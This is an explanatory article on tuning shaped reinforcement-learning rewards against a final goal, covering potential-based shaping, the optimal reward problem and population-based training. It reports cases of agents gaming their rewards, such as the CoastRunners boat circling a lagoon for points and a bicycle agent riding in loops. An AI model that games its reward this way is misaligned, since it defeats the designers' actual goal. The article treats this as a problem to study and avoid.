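# Tuning shaped rewards against a final goal: population-based training and other outer loops

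## Shaped rewards and the problem of setting their weights by hand

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the central idea as specifying the agent's goal rather than exactly how it should behave. In practice, designers usually also add smaller rewards for events along the way, multiply each one by a weight, and adjust the weights until the agent does roughly what they hoped. Agents trained with bad weights learn the wrong behaviour, so researchers have looked for ways to set the weights using the results of training. The best-known is population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones.

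For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have to return to its charging dock. At every step, it uses a rule called a policy, usually a neural network, to choose a move based on its sensor readings. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot docks or runs out of time. The final goal is the outcome the designer wants, which here is for the robot to be on its dock. The simplest reward for that goal is 1 when the robot docks and 0 at every other step.

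Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. At γ = 0.99, docking after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and docking after 200 steps about 0.13, so a faster route is worth more.

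This reward is sparse, meaning it arrives rarely and only at the end. An untrained policy moves the robot more or less at random. If the route to the dock has twenty junctions with four exits each, and a wrong turn ends the attempt, the robot will get home about once in a trillion tries. Every other attempt has a return of exactly zero, whether the robot stopped a metre short of the dock or never left the bedroom, so an algorithm that learns by comparing returns can't use those attempts to improve the policy.

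Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty with Humanoid, a benchmark in which a simulated body has to travel as far or as fast as it can. The agent must explore until it happens to find behavior that improves the measure, which can take prohibitively long. They also point out that there are many ways to cover ground, so an agent rewarded for distance alone might run with its arms flailing, or roll.

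Shaping terms are the usual remedy. A shaping term is an extra reward for an intermediate event or for progress. The vacuum cleaner's designer might pay a little for every metre gained towards the dock, and perhaps charge a little for every bump into the furniture. The robot then trains on a weighted sum, its internal reward:

internal reward = docking + w₁ × (metres gained) − w₂ × (bumps)

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are reward weights. With the shaped reward, nearly every attempt has a different return, so the learner can tell a better attempt from a worse one long before it first reaches the dock. Someone still has to choose w₁ and w₂. According to Faust and colleagues, practitioners start with a simple reward, train a policy and watch what it does. They then add a term or change a weight and retrain, repeating this until training is tractable and the agent behaves as intended.

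### How hand-set weights go wrong

A small change in one weight can change which policy is best. Suppose we ignore discounting and the progress term, and the only way to the dock runs between chair legs and involves twelve bumps. With a bump weight of 0.05, docking earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the best policy is to dock. With a bump weight of 0.1, docking earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the best policy is to stay put and earn nothing. The best policy changes at a weight of about 0.083, and a designer who only meant that bumps are bad could have chosen a weight on either side of it.

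Rewarding progress has its own hazards. In a classic example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) drew on ideas from behavioural psychology to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the agent received reward for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop. Each lap brought the bicycle back to where it was, but the agent earned reward again for the part of the lap that headed towards the goal. With discounting, an endless series of laps has a finite value, so a small enough weight on progress would make reaching the goal worth more than circling, but nobody can tell in advance how small that weight must be.

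The best-known later case is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for completing it. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classed the points for targets as a shaping reward that had changed the optimal policy. The game's makers had chosen the points, and OpenAI adopted them.

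The failures of those two agents were obvious, but driving research suggests that the damage is often harder to see. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found shaping in 13 of them, with two more arguable cases. The designers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, not changing lanes, and steering straight at all times. Each of these usually goes with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

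Knox and colleagues worry more that such a term can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent could ever reach. The designer sees the faster learning and keeps the term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example. A reward for staying near the centreline quickly teaches a car to keep on the road, but combined with the usual safety rewards, it can leave the car permanently trailing slowly behind other traffic. The survey still describes shaping as effective in the absence of a better way to learn.

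### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

There is one kind of shaping term that cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward have this property. Their result starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state s, where a state is the whole situation at one moment. The designer may pick any Φ; for the vacuum cleaner, minus the distance to the dock in metres is a natural choice. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the extra reward

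F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Roughly speaking, the agent gets a positive reward for gaining potential and a negative one for losing it. At γ = 0.99, moving from five metres away to four gives 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and moving back gives −0.95. With the second step discounted, the round trip is worth 0.0995. Standing still at five metres for two steps is worth the same, so the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth.

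This works because the terms cancel. Add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode of T steps, from s₀ to s_T, and every Φ in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first part vanishes if the potential is zero where the episode ends, as it is at the dock. It also vanishes if the episode goes on forever and Φ stays bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The return of every policy from that starting point shifts by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

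Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* traces this half of the theorem to an assumption about how the environment changes state. So a term that is not potential-based may be harmless in a particular task, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

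Most of the terms that designers write are in that position. A lane-change penalty, for example, penalizes a car twice if it moves left and then returns to its old lane. No potential function can produce this result, because potential-based rewards around a closed loop add up to zero (discounting aside). For walking robots, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares direct shaping, which gives the current value of Φ as a reward at every step, with the potential-based version, which rewards improvement in Φ. Under direct shaping, a robot keeps receiving reward for as long as it holds a high-scoring posture.

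A designer who keeps to the safe form still has to set a weight. If Φ satisfies the theorem, so does ten times Φ or a hundredth of it, because the theorem concerns which policy is optimal, not how quickly a learner finds it. Training usually stops before the policy is optimal, and the scale of the shaping term affects how far short it falls. If the potential is too small, the robot is back to wandering, and if it is too large, the shaping can swamp the reward for docking early in learning.

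The theorem protects the original reward, so it helps only if that reward was right. Knox and colleagues point out that in driving the designer has no given true objective, so true reward and shaping reward can be hard to tell apart.

### What experts do by trial and error

Designers are left to set the weights by judgement and experiment. Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent reported trial and error. The researchers then tested the effects of this practice.

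Their test bed was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The training reward is defined by four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

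Booth and colleagues first ran a computer search over 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the functions by the true score. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so a reward function that did well with one discount factor did not reliably do well with the other. Changing the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the algorithm makes at each update, gave a correlation of 0.11.

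Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 rewards. Five of the six pairs of algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25. One reward function reached a mean cumulative score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. With only ten runs per reward, some of the variation could be noise, but the differences persisted when the researchers reran the most extreme discount-factor and learning-rate cases a thousand times. At least in this grid, how good a set of reward values was depended on the algorithm and its settings, so a designer who changes the discount factor may have to tune the rewards again.

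Thirty participants from four US research universities, most of them doctoral students, then had an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. They received 40 dollars, plus 10 more if they placed in the top ten. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse true reward without shaping, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward anyway.

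Fifty-three per cent of them submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were valid, compared with 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. The researchers computed the optimal policy for each reward directly, so bad luck in training cannot explain these failures.

They also report that 68 per cent overfitted their reward to a particular algorithm or its settings. That is 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts. The test was fairly easy to fail, because a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice on any one of three standard algorithms. Some of the gaps were very large, though. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of those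 algorithms for one that scored 1,031.

The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and the transcripts suggest where the invalid rewards came from. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number. One reasoned that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so gave the agent 0.3 for every step when it was hungry but not thirsty. The optimal policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. The numbers are reasonable enough as a ranking of single moments, but the agent maximises their sum over time, and only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this.

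These results all come from one toy problem and a one-hour session, and engineers who have months to work on a single robot may well do better. But they also have to set far more than four numbers, and they usually cannot compute the optimal policy to check their choices.

Booth and colleagues advise practitioners to define two rewards, one that measures the true task and one that is a setting of the learning algorithm, used only to help it learn. With the two separated, tuning by hand resembles an ordinary search in which a person proposes weights, trains an agent, measures it on the true task, and proposes again. People do this slowly, trying a few candidates at a time and judging partly by eye. A program might do it instead, setting the weights by how well the trained agents do on the final goal.

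## Learning on one reward and selecting on another

A program that tunes reward weights has two problems to solve, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. For a given set of weights w = (w₁, w₂, …), the agent learns a policy that collects as much internal reward as it can. The outer problem is to choose w so that the trained agent does well on the final goal. In symbols,

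π(w) = the policy π that maximises J_inner(π, w)

w* = the weights w that maximise J_outer(π(w))

Here J_inner(π, w) is the expected return of policy π when w sets the rewards. J_outer is the outer score, the designer's measurement of the final goal. For the vacuum cleaner, it might be the share of attempts that end on the dock. The inner loop changes the policy, and the slower outer loop changes the weights. Real training usually stops before the policy is optimal, so from here on π(w) means the policy the learner has reached when training on w ends.

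In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) wrote the problem in this form for agents that play a team video game. Their J_inner is the expected discounted sum of an agent's internal rewards, and their J_outer is the probability that the agent's team wins.

The agent learns only from the internal reward, not from the outer score. If the designer changed the outer score but kept the same reward weights, training would produce the same policy. The internal reward may include a term for the goal, as it does for docking, but the agent still maximises the whole sum, and only the weights are chosen to serve the final goal.

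This division of labour lets a designer use a measurement that is too sparse to learn from. The outer loop only has to compare trained agents, and a robot that docks in 60 of 100 test attempts is clearly better than one that docks in 20. The loop still needs a goal that a program can measure. Bailey (2025) writes that when designers can state the goal explicitly, they can use how close the learned behaviour comes to it as a signal for optimising the reward.

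### A bonus at a checkpoint

Consider an agent that has reached a checkpoint on the way to a goal. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode. The designer has added a bonus c for touching the checkpoint, and the agent can step away and touch it again every two steps. Alternatively, it can take the bonus once and go on to the goal, ten steps later. With γ = 0.95, the two plans are worth

looping: c + γ²c + γ⁴c + … = c / (1 − γ²) ≈ 10.26c

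going on: c + γ¹⁰ ≈ c + 0.599

Looping becomes the best policy once 9.26c exceeds 0.599, which happens at a bonus of about 0.065, less than a tenth of the value of the goal.

| Bonus c | Value of looping | Value of going on | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | go on |
| 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.63 | go on |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.70 | loop |
| 1 | 10.26 | 1.60 | loop |

Setting c to zero avoids the risk, but a weak learner may then never find the goal. Suppose that an agent moving at random gets from the start to the checkpoint in one attempt out of 100, and from the checkpoint to the goal one time in 100. Without a bonus, it gets a reward about once in 10,000 attempts. If training lasts 1,000 attempts, there is a 90 per cent chance that it never gets one. With a small bonus, it gets some reward in about one attempt out of 100 from the beginning, so it can learn the way to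 the checkpoint and explore from there.

An outer loop could train one agent on each of the four bonuses and measure how often each agent reaches the goal. The agent with no bonus would most likely score close to zero because it learned nothing. The agents with bonuses of 0.1 and 1 would also score close to zero, because they learned to maximize their reward by circling the checkpoint, and a better learner would circle it even more reliably. The agent with a bonus of 0.03 has a fair chance of finding the goal and a reason to prefer it once found, so the outer loop would choose 0.03.

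The outer loop can make this choice without knowing the 0.065 threshold. This is useful because the threshold applies to a learner that has already discovered both plans. Until an agent has found the goal, looping is the best plan it has tried, and an agent that explores little might settle into looping even at 0.05. A learner that can find the goal unaided would do just as well with no bonus. The right value of c therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, and the outer loop finds it by testing that learner.

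Researchers have had the same problem with rewards for exploring unfamiliar places, which they often add when the goal is hard to find. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how such rewards can change the optimal policy. In the "noisy TV problem", an agent neglects the task and keeps returning to something random because it never becomes familiar. A version in the video game Montezuma's Revenge is called "dancing with skulls" because the agent tends to seek out risky situations.

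### Rewards that evolved

The idea of learning on one signal and selecting on another comes from simulations of evolution. Natural selection acts on survival and offspring, but an animal learns from signals like pain and the taste of food, and evolution has shaped what it finds rewarding.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built a small artificial world on this pattern, with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The action network determined its moves and changed through learning, while the evaluation network scored each situation and stayed fixed for life. When the score rose from one step to the next, learning reinforced the move just made. Selection rather than a programmer shaped the evaluation network, because agents whose inherited scores steered them towards food and away from carnivores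 lived longer and left more descendants.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation, but they published few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075.5 steps on average, and those with learning alone lasted 1,014.6. Those with evolution alone lasted 836.9, less than the 863.8 for agents that moved at random.

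The original ordering still holds, but adding inheritance improved on learning alone by only about 6 per cent. The limit on run length hides some of the difference, because 479 of the populations with both learning and inheritance were still alive at the end, compared with 347 of those with learning alone.

Batali and Grundy also simulated evolving populations in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996). They argued that an animal's innate way of judging its actions has to evolve along with the behaviour it judges.

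### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this picture into a definition that applies to any learner. It has four ingredients:

- an agent A, including its learning algorithm and all its settings;
- a set R of reward functions that the agent could learn from;
- a range of environments E, with a probability for each;
- a fitness function F, which gives a number to the agent's whole history h in an environment.

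The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness:

r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the history of agent A learning from r in an environment drawn from the range.

This is the two-level problem again, with fitness as the outer score and the reward function in place of the weights. One difference is that F covers the agent's entire life, including the time it spends learning. A reward that makes an agent learn faster therefore raises its fitness, even if the agent would have ended up with the same policy without it.

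Singh and colleagues introduced the grid with food and water that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger, and drinking adds nothing to it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not, a thirst penalty of 0.04.

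Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst had a positive penalty of this kind, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the reward for being free of thirst was too high, the agent did not eat often enough. A search that ranks rewards by food eaten discards such rewards, and would have discarded the one from Booth's study that kept the agent at the water.

### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

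A longer article by the same group, Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), shows how an agent can eat more by learning from something other than eating. The agent moves around a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm unless it is on the same square. The agent's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

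The agent keeps a model of what each action leads to and, at every step, plans the best course according to that model. The internal reward has two terms:

internal reward = w₁ × (has just eaten) + w₂ × (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is close to 1 for something it has not done for a long time, and 0 for something it did on the previous step.

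The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 reward exactly what the designer wants, but with them the agent ate an average of 1.086 worms in its life. An agent that moved at random ate 60.51. The best weights the researchers found were w₁ = 0.147 and w₂ = 0.989, with which the agent ate 408.70. Under those weights, repeating an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.89, while eating a worm adds 0.15.

This happens because the agent's model treats what the agent can currently observe as the whole situation, leaving out which corridors it has just found empty. The model therefore keeps predicting a worm where there used to be one, and an agent rewarded only for eating gets stuck acting on those predictions. Rewarding neglected actions makes the agent visit all three corridors repeatedly, so it finds the worms even though the model is still wrong. It still needs some reward for eating, or it would not eat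 the worms it finds.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same experiment for 200,000 steps and added a comparison with an agent that does keep track of where the worm could be. That agent ate 0.1153 worms per step, against 0.0745 for the limited agent with the best internal reward. The internal reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory. The limited agent's rate was nearly twice its rate over 10,000 steps, perhaps because slow early learning lowers the average less in a longer run.

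If the internal reward works by compensating for a limitation, its advantage should disappear when the limitation does. Sorg and colleagues tested this with an agent that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Getting a worm in this grid never takes more than eight steps of planning, so at a depth of eight or more, the agent with the plain eating reward already behaved optimally and no other reward could improve on it. At a depth of zero, both agents acted at random, whatever their reward. At depths in between, the tuned reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

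The researchers built these grids to expose particular weaknesses and chose reward terms that they expected to help, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about other tasks. They also tested Acrobot, a standard benchmark in which a two-part arm, driven only at its middle joint, must swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. The best internal reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it shortened the total time over 50 episodes at every setting except the one with the coarsest representation of the arm's position. The gain was much smaller than in the worm grid.

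Potential-based shaping could not have produced the result with the worms. Elfwing and colleagues (2008) had already used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate solutions, to search for shaping rewards along with other settings of the learner. Singh and colleagues call this the closest work to their own, but point out that shaping as Ng, Harada and Russell define it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When an agent plans with a faulty model, the policy that looks optimal to it under the eating reward is the one that gets stuck. To avoid getting stuck, the agent needs a reward that changes which policy looks best to it.

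They also cite a result by Wiewiora that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is. Learning gradually overwrites those estimates, so the effect fades. In another experiment, boxes hold food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward favours opening boxes from the start, so that the agent is already good at it when the food arrives. A shaping reward would help here only if its effect lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

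Later searches went beyond weights and tables of values. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), for example, evolved small programs that compute the reward, and reported that agents learned better from these rewards than from the task's natural reward.

### A guarantee, and what it assumes

Tuning against the final goal comes with a modest guarantee. Let S(w) be the average outer score of a given learner after training on weights w. Let W be the set of weights that the search covers, and let w₀ be the setting that switches every shaping term off and leaves the plain reward for the goal. A perfect search finds the w* in W with the highest score, so S(w*) ≥ S(w) for every w in W. If w₀ is one of those settings, it follows that

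S(w*) ≥ S(w₀).

In other words, the tuned agent does at least as well as the same agent trained without shaping. Singh and colleagues state this result for their optimal reward, and it holds by definition, however badly the designer chose the shaping terms. If one term rewards the vacuum cleaner for hitting furniture, a perfect search can set its weight to zero. By the same argument, the tuned agent does at least as well as one trained with hand-tuned weights, provided that W includes those weights.

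Unlike Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, this guarantee allows shaping terms of any form, but it covers only the measured score of one learner. The guaranteed minimum can also be very low. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on winning alone, it did not learn anything, so in their game the guarantee meant only that tuning would do no worse than an agent that had learned nothing.

In practice, most of the assumptions fail to some degree. The search may not include the unshaped reward. If it starts from positive weights and only multiplies them, say by 0.8 or 1.2, no weight ever reaches zero.

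The search is also imperfect. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions, using values they had chosen from earlier experience, and claimed only to have found a good reward, not the optimal one. Even one lifetime of 10,000 steps per candidate adds up to 540 million steps. A designer whose agents each take days to train can test far fewer candidates, and if each gets only a few noisy runs, the winner may have scored best by chance.

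The guarantee compares the tuned agent with an unshaped agent that had the same amount of training, and it leaves out the training used on rejected candidates. With as much training as the whole search used, the unshaped agent might have found the goal by itself. In the checkpoint example, a search over 20 bonuses uses 20,000 attempts. An unshaped agent with that many attempts would have about an 86 per cent chance of reaching the goal at least once.

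The argument also relies on S(w) being fixed, but S(w) changes when other agents are learning at the same time. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each agent's fitness then depends on what the others currently do, so the best reward keeps changing, with no clear point at which it would settle. Weights that won an earlier comparison may therefore no longer be the best later in training. In a capture-the-flag game, for example, a bonus for guarding one's own flag may be worth little against beginners but a lot once opponents have learned to steal it.

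Finally, the guarantee covers only the outer score in the situations where the search measured it. If that score misses part of what the designer wants, or the agent is later used in different situations, the agent can be worse even though S(w*) is higher than S(w₀).

The definition of S(w) also assumes that an agent trains with one set of reward weights from beginning to end, so every new candidate needs a complete training run. Population-based training avoids this by changing the reward weights while agents are still learning.

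## How population-based training works

Population-based training (PBT) replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones while all of them are still learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, a year before the work on capture the flag. They designed it for hyperparameters in general, meaning settings of the training process that ordinary learning does not change, such as the learning rate. Reward weights are such settings, so PBT can tune them too.

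### The algorithm

Each member of the population, or worker, has a neural network, a set of hyperparameters and a latest score. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
give every worker a random network and random settings
each worker repeats until training ends:
    TRAIN     update the network, using the current settings
    EVALUATE  measure the network's score
    READY?    if too few steps have passed since the last check,
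              go back to TRAIN
    COPY      if the score is in the bottom 20%, take over the network
              and settings of a random worker in the top 20%
    PERTURB   after copying, multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random
keep the network with the highest score
```

The training step is ordinary reinforcement learning, the inner loop from the previous section. When the settings include reward weights, each worker trains on its own version of the internal reward.

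The evaluation supplies the outer score. Jaderberg and colleagues used the mean reward over a worker's last ten training episodes in their reinforcement learning experiments, so evaluation required almost no extra computation. The score can differ from the objective the network trains on, but the two should be correlated.

If the population is tuning reward weights, the score used to rank workers must not depend on those weights. A robot vacuum that earns 2 for every metre gained collects more internal reward than one that earns 1, even if both drive the same route. Ranking workers by internal reward would therefore favour large weights, regardless of how the robots behaved.

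A worker is ready for a check once it has trained for enough steps since the last one, between 1 million and 10 million in these experiments. The wait gives the network time to respond to its settings before they are kept or replaced based on its score.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the copying step "exploit". In a population of 20, the four lowest-scoring workers each copy one of the top four, chosen at random, and the other 16 continue with their own networks and settings. The researchers also tried a more cautious rule, in which a worker picks another at random and copies it only if the other's mean score over the last ten episodes is higher and the difference passes a statistical test.

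The perturbation step, called "explore", changes the copied settings. Each setting independently goes up or down by 20 per cent, so a worker with three settings ends up with one of eight combinations. Repeated changes can take a setting outside its starting range. A worker can instead resample a setting by drawing a new value from the starting range.

The details of PBT vary between software packages. In Ray, an open-source library, the bottom quarter copies from the top quarter by default, and each copied setting has a one-in-four chance of being resampled instead of multiplied.

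Suppose ten robot vacuum cleaners train this way, scored by how often they dock, and one has a bump weight of 0.1. In the earlier example with the chair legs, the best policy under that weight was to stay put, so this robot ends up with one of the lowest scores. It copies the network and settings of a robot that docks reliably with a bump weight of 0.05, then continues training with the weight changed to 0.04 or 0.06. If the weight rises to 0.06 and then rises again in two later rounds of copying, it reaches 0.086, just above the threshold of 0.083. A robot with that weight gradually unlearns docking, its score falls, and it again copies a better robot.

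Workers don't have to wait for each other. Each one saves its score, network and settings to shared storage, and reads what the others have saved when it is ready to compare scores. The comparison is a little uneven because some workers will have trained for longer than others. Ray also has a synchronised mode, which stops all the workers at the same point to compare scores.

### Compared with grid search and tuning in sequence

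DeepMind's announcement *Population based training of neural networks* (Jaderberg, 2017) describes PBT as a hybrid of random search and hand-tuning. Random search trains many agents at once, each with randomly chosen settings, and keeps the best. Grid search does the same with a regular list of values. Both take only as long as a single training run, but an agent that starts with bad settings keeps them to the end, which wastes most of the computing time spent on it.

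In hand-tuning, a person trains one run after another, each from scratch, and uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Bayesian optimisation automates that choice by fitting a statistical model to the results. Both methods need many successive runs, which can take weeks or months.

Suppose a designer has enough computing for 20 training runs of one day each. Tuning in sequence takes 20 days on one machine, while grid search and PBT each take one day on 20 machines. All three use about the same amount of computing, but PBT makes use of the results during that one day. Jaderberg writes that PBT adds no computational overhead, which is true compared with a random search of the same size. PBT still uses 20 times as much computing as a single run on settings the designer already trusts.

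PBT also searches for something different. The earlier version of the two-level problem asked for one set of weights, w*, to use throughout training. Jaderberg and colleagues allow the settings to change at every step, so the outer problem becomes

h* = the sequence (h₁, h₂, …, h_T) after which the trained network has the highest score

where h₁ is the group of settings at the first step and T is the number of steps. Even with one setting, ten possible values and only 20 moments at which it can change, there are 10²⁰ sequences. PBT tries a tiny fraction of them. At each check, it keeps the partly trained networks that score best at that moment, without looking ahead to which would be best at the end.

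### An example with two variables

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem small enough to work out by hand. The "network" is just two numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, and the settings are two weights, h₀ and h₁:

true score: Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

training score: Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

The highest possible true score is 1.2, when both variables are zero. A worker can measure Q but can train only on Q̂. The weights [1, 1] would make the two scores identical, but in the example nobody knows this.

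Two workers start at (0.9, 0.9), where the true score is −0.42. One trains with weights [1, 0] and the other with [0, 1]. Training with [1, 0] brings θ₀ down to zero but leaves θ₁ at 0.9, because θ₁ has no effect on that worker's training score. Its true score ends at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The other worker ends with the same true score, with θ₀ at 0.9 and θ₁ at zero. A grid search over these two settings therefore can't score higher than 0.39.

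In the PBT version, the weaker worker copies the better one's values of θ₀ and θ₁ every four steps, then slightly changes the direction in which it trains. With these two additions, the workers reach the optimum of 1.2. The researchers also tried each addition alone and found that most of the improvement came from copying, with the change of direction adding only a little.

A small calculation shows how copying can have such a large effect. Suppose each worker's weights stay fixed, workers copy only the solution, and each training step multiplies the variable a worker is working on by 0.9. If the two workers tie, B copies A.

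| Step | A, weights [1, 0] | Score of A | B, weights [0, 1] | Score of B | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 | none |
| 4 | (0.59, 0.90) | 0.04 | (0.90, 0.59) | 0.04 | B copies A |
| 8 | (0.39, 0.90) | 0.24 | (0.59, 0.59) | 0.50 | A copies B |
| 12 | (0.39, 0.59) | 0.70 | (0.59, 0.39) | 0.70 | B copies A |
| 16 | (0.25, 0.59) | 0.79 | (0.39, 0.39) | 0.90 | A copies B |

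After 40 steps, the better score is 1.18, so PBT has found a good solution even though neither worker ever had a good set of weights. A can only reduce θ₀ and B can only reduce θ₁, but each continues from the other's progress, so both variables shrink over time.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, a worker that copies a network also copies its settings. If B did that at step 4, both workers would have a weight of 0 on θ₁, and multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2 would leave it at 0. Both would then end at 0.39, the same result as without copying.

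Resampling solves this. In a rerun of the example from Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, which uses a slightly different true score, workers copy the settings along with the solution, and each setting has a 50% chance of being resampled. At the first check, the weaker worker copied the weights [0, 1], and multiplying by 1.2 left the first weight at 0. At the second check, that worker drew new weights of 0.92 and 0.63, and it soon took the lead. The next ten altered copies failed to beat it, but the eleventh did, by 1.1925 to 1.1921. After 100 steps, both workers were within 0.0001 of the optimum, compared with 0.39 and 0.59 for fixed weights.

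The same thing can happen with reward weights. If every worker starts with a shaping term's weight at zero, multiplication alone will never change it.

### The experiments of 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on three sets of games, on machine translation and on image generation. For the games, they compared it with a random search that used the same number of workers and training steps. For both methods, they reported the score of the best agent in the population as a percentage of human performance.

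| Task | Workers | Settings tuned | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | learning rate, entropy cost, unroll length | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | learning rate, entropy cost, intrinsic-reward weight | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | learning rate | 36% | 39% |
| English–German translation | 32 | learning rate, three dropout rates | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
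| Image generation | 45 | two learning rates | 6.45 Inception score | 6.89 Inception score |

The entropy cost controls how strongly training encourages an agent to keep its choices varied. The unroll length is the number of steps the agent's network runs before each update, which affects how well the agent learns to use its memory. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

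DeepMind Lab is a collection of 3D environments, many of them mazes. PBT scored higher than random search on 12 of the 15 levels, the same on one and slightly lower on the other two. On a level where the agent has to remember the goal's location in a maze, PBT gradually lengthened the unroll, and the score rose from 114.2 to 149.4.

The Atari experiment is the one most relevant to reward design, because the settings included a reward weight. The agents were Feudal Networks, which have two parts. A Manager sets directions to move in, and a Worker, which is part of the agent and not a member of the population, chooses the actions. As *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the Worker learns from a weighted sum:

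internal reward = R + αRᴵ

Here R is the reward from the game, Rᴵ is an intrinsic reward for following the Manager's directions, and α is the weight on Rᴵ. PBT could therefore change the reward the Worker learned from while ranking agents by their results in the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose from 6,506 without PBT to 9,001 with it.

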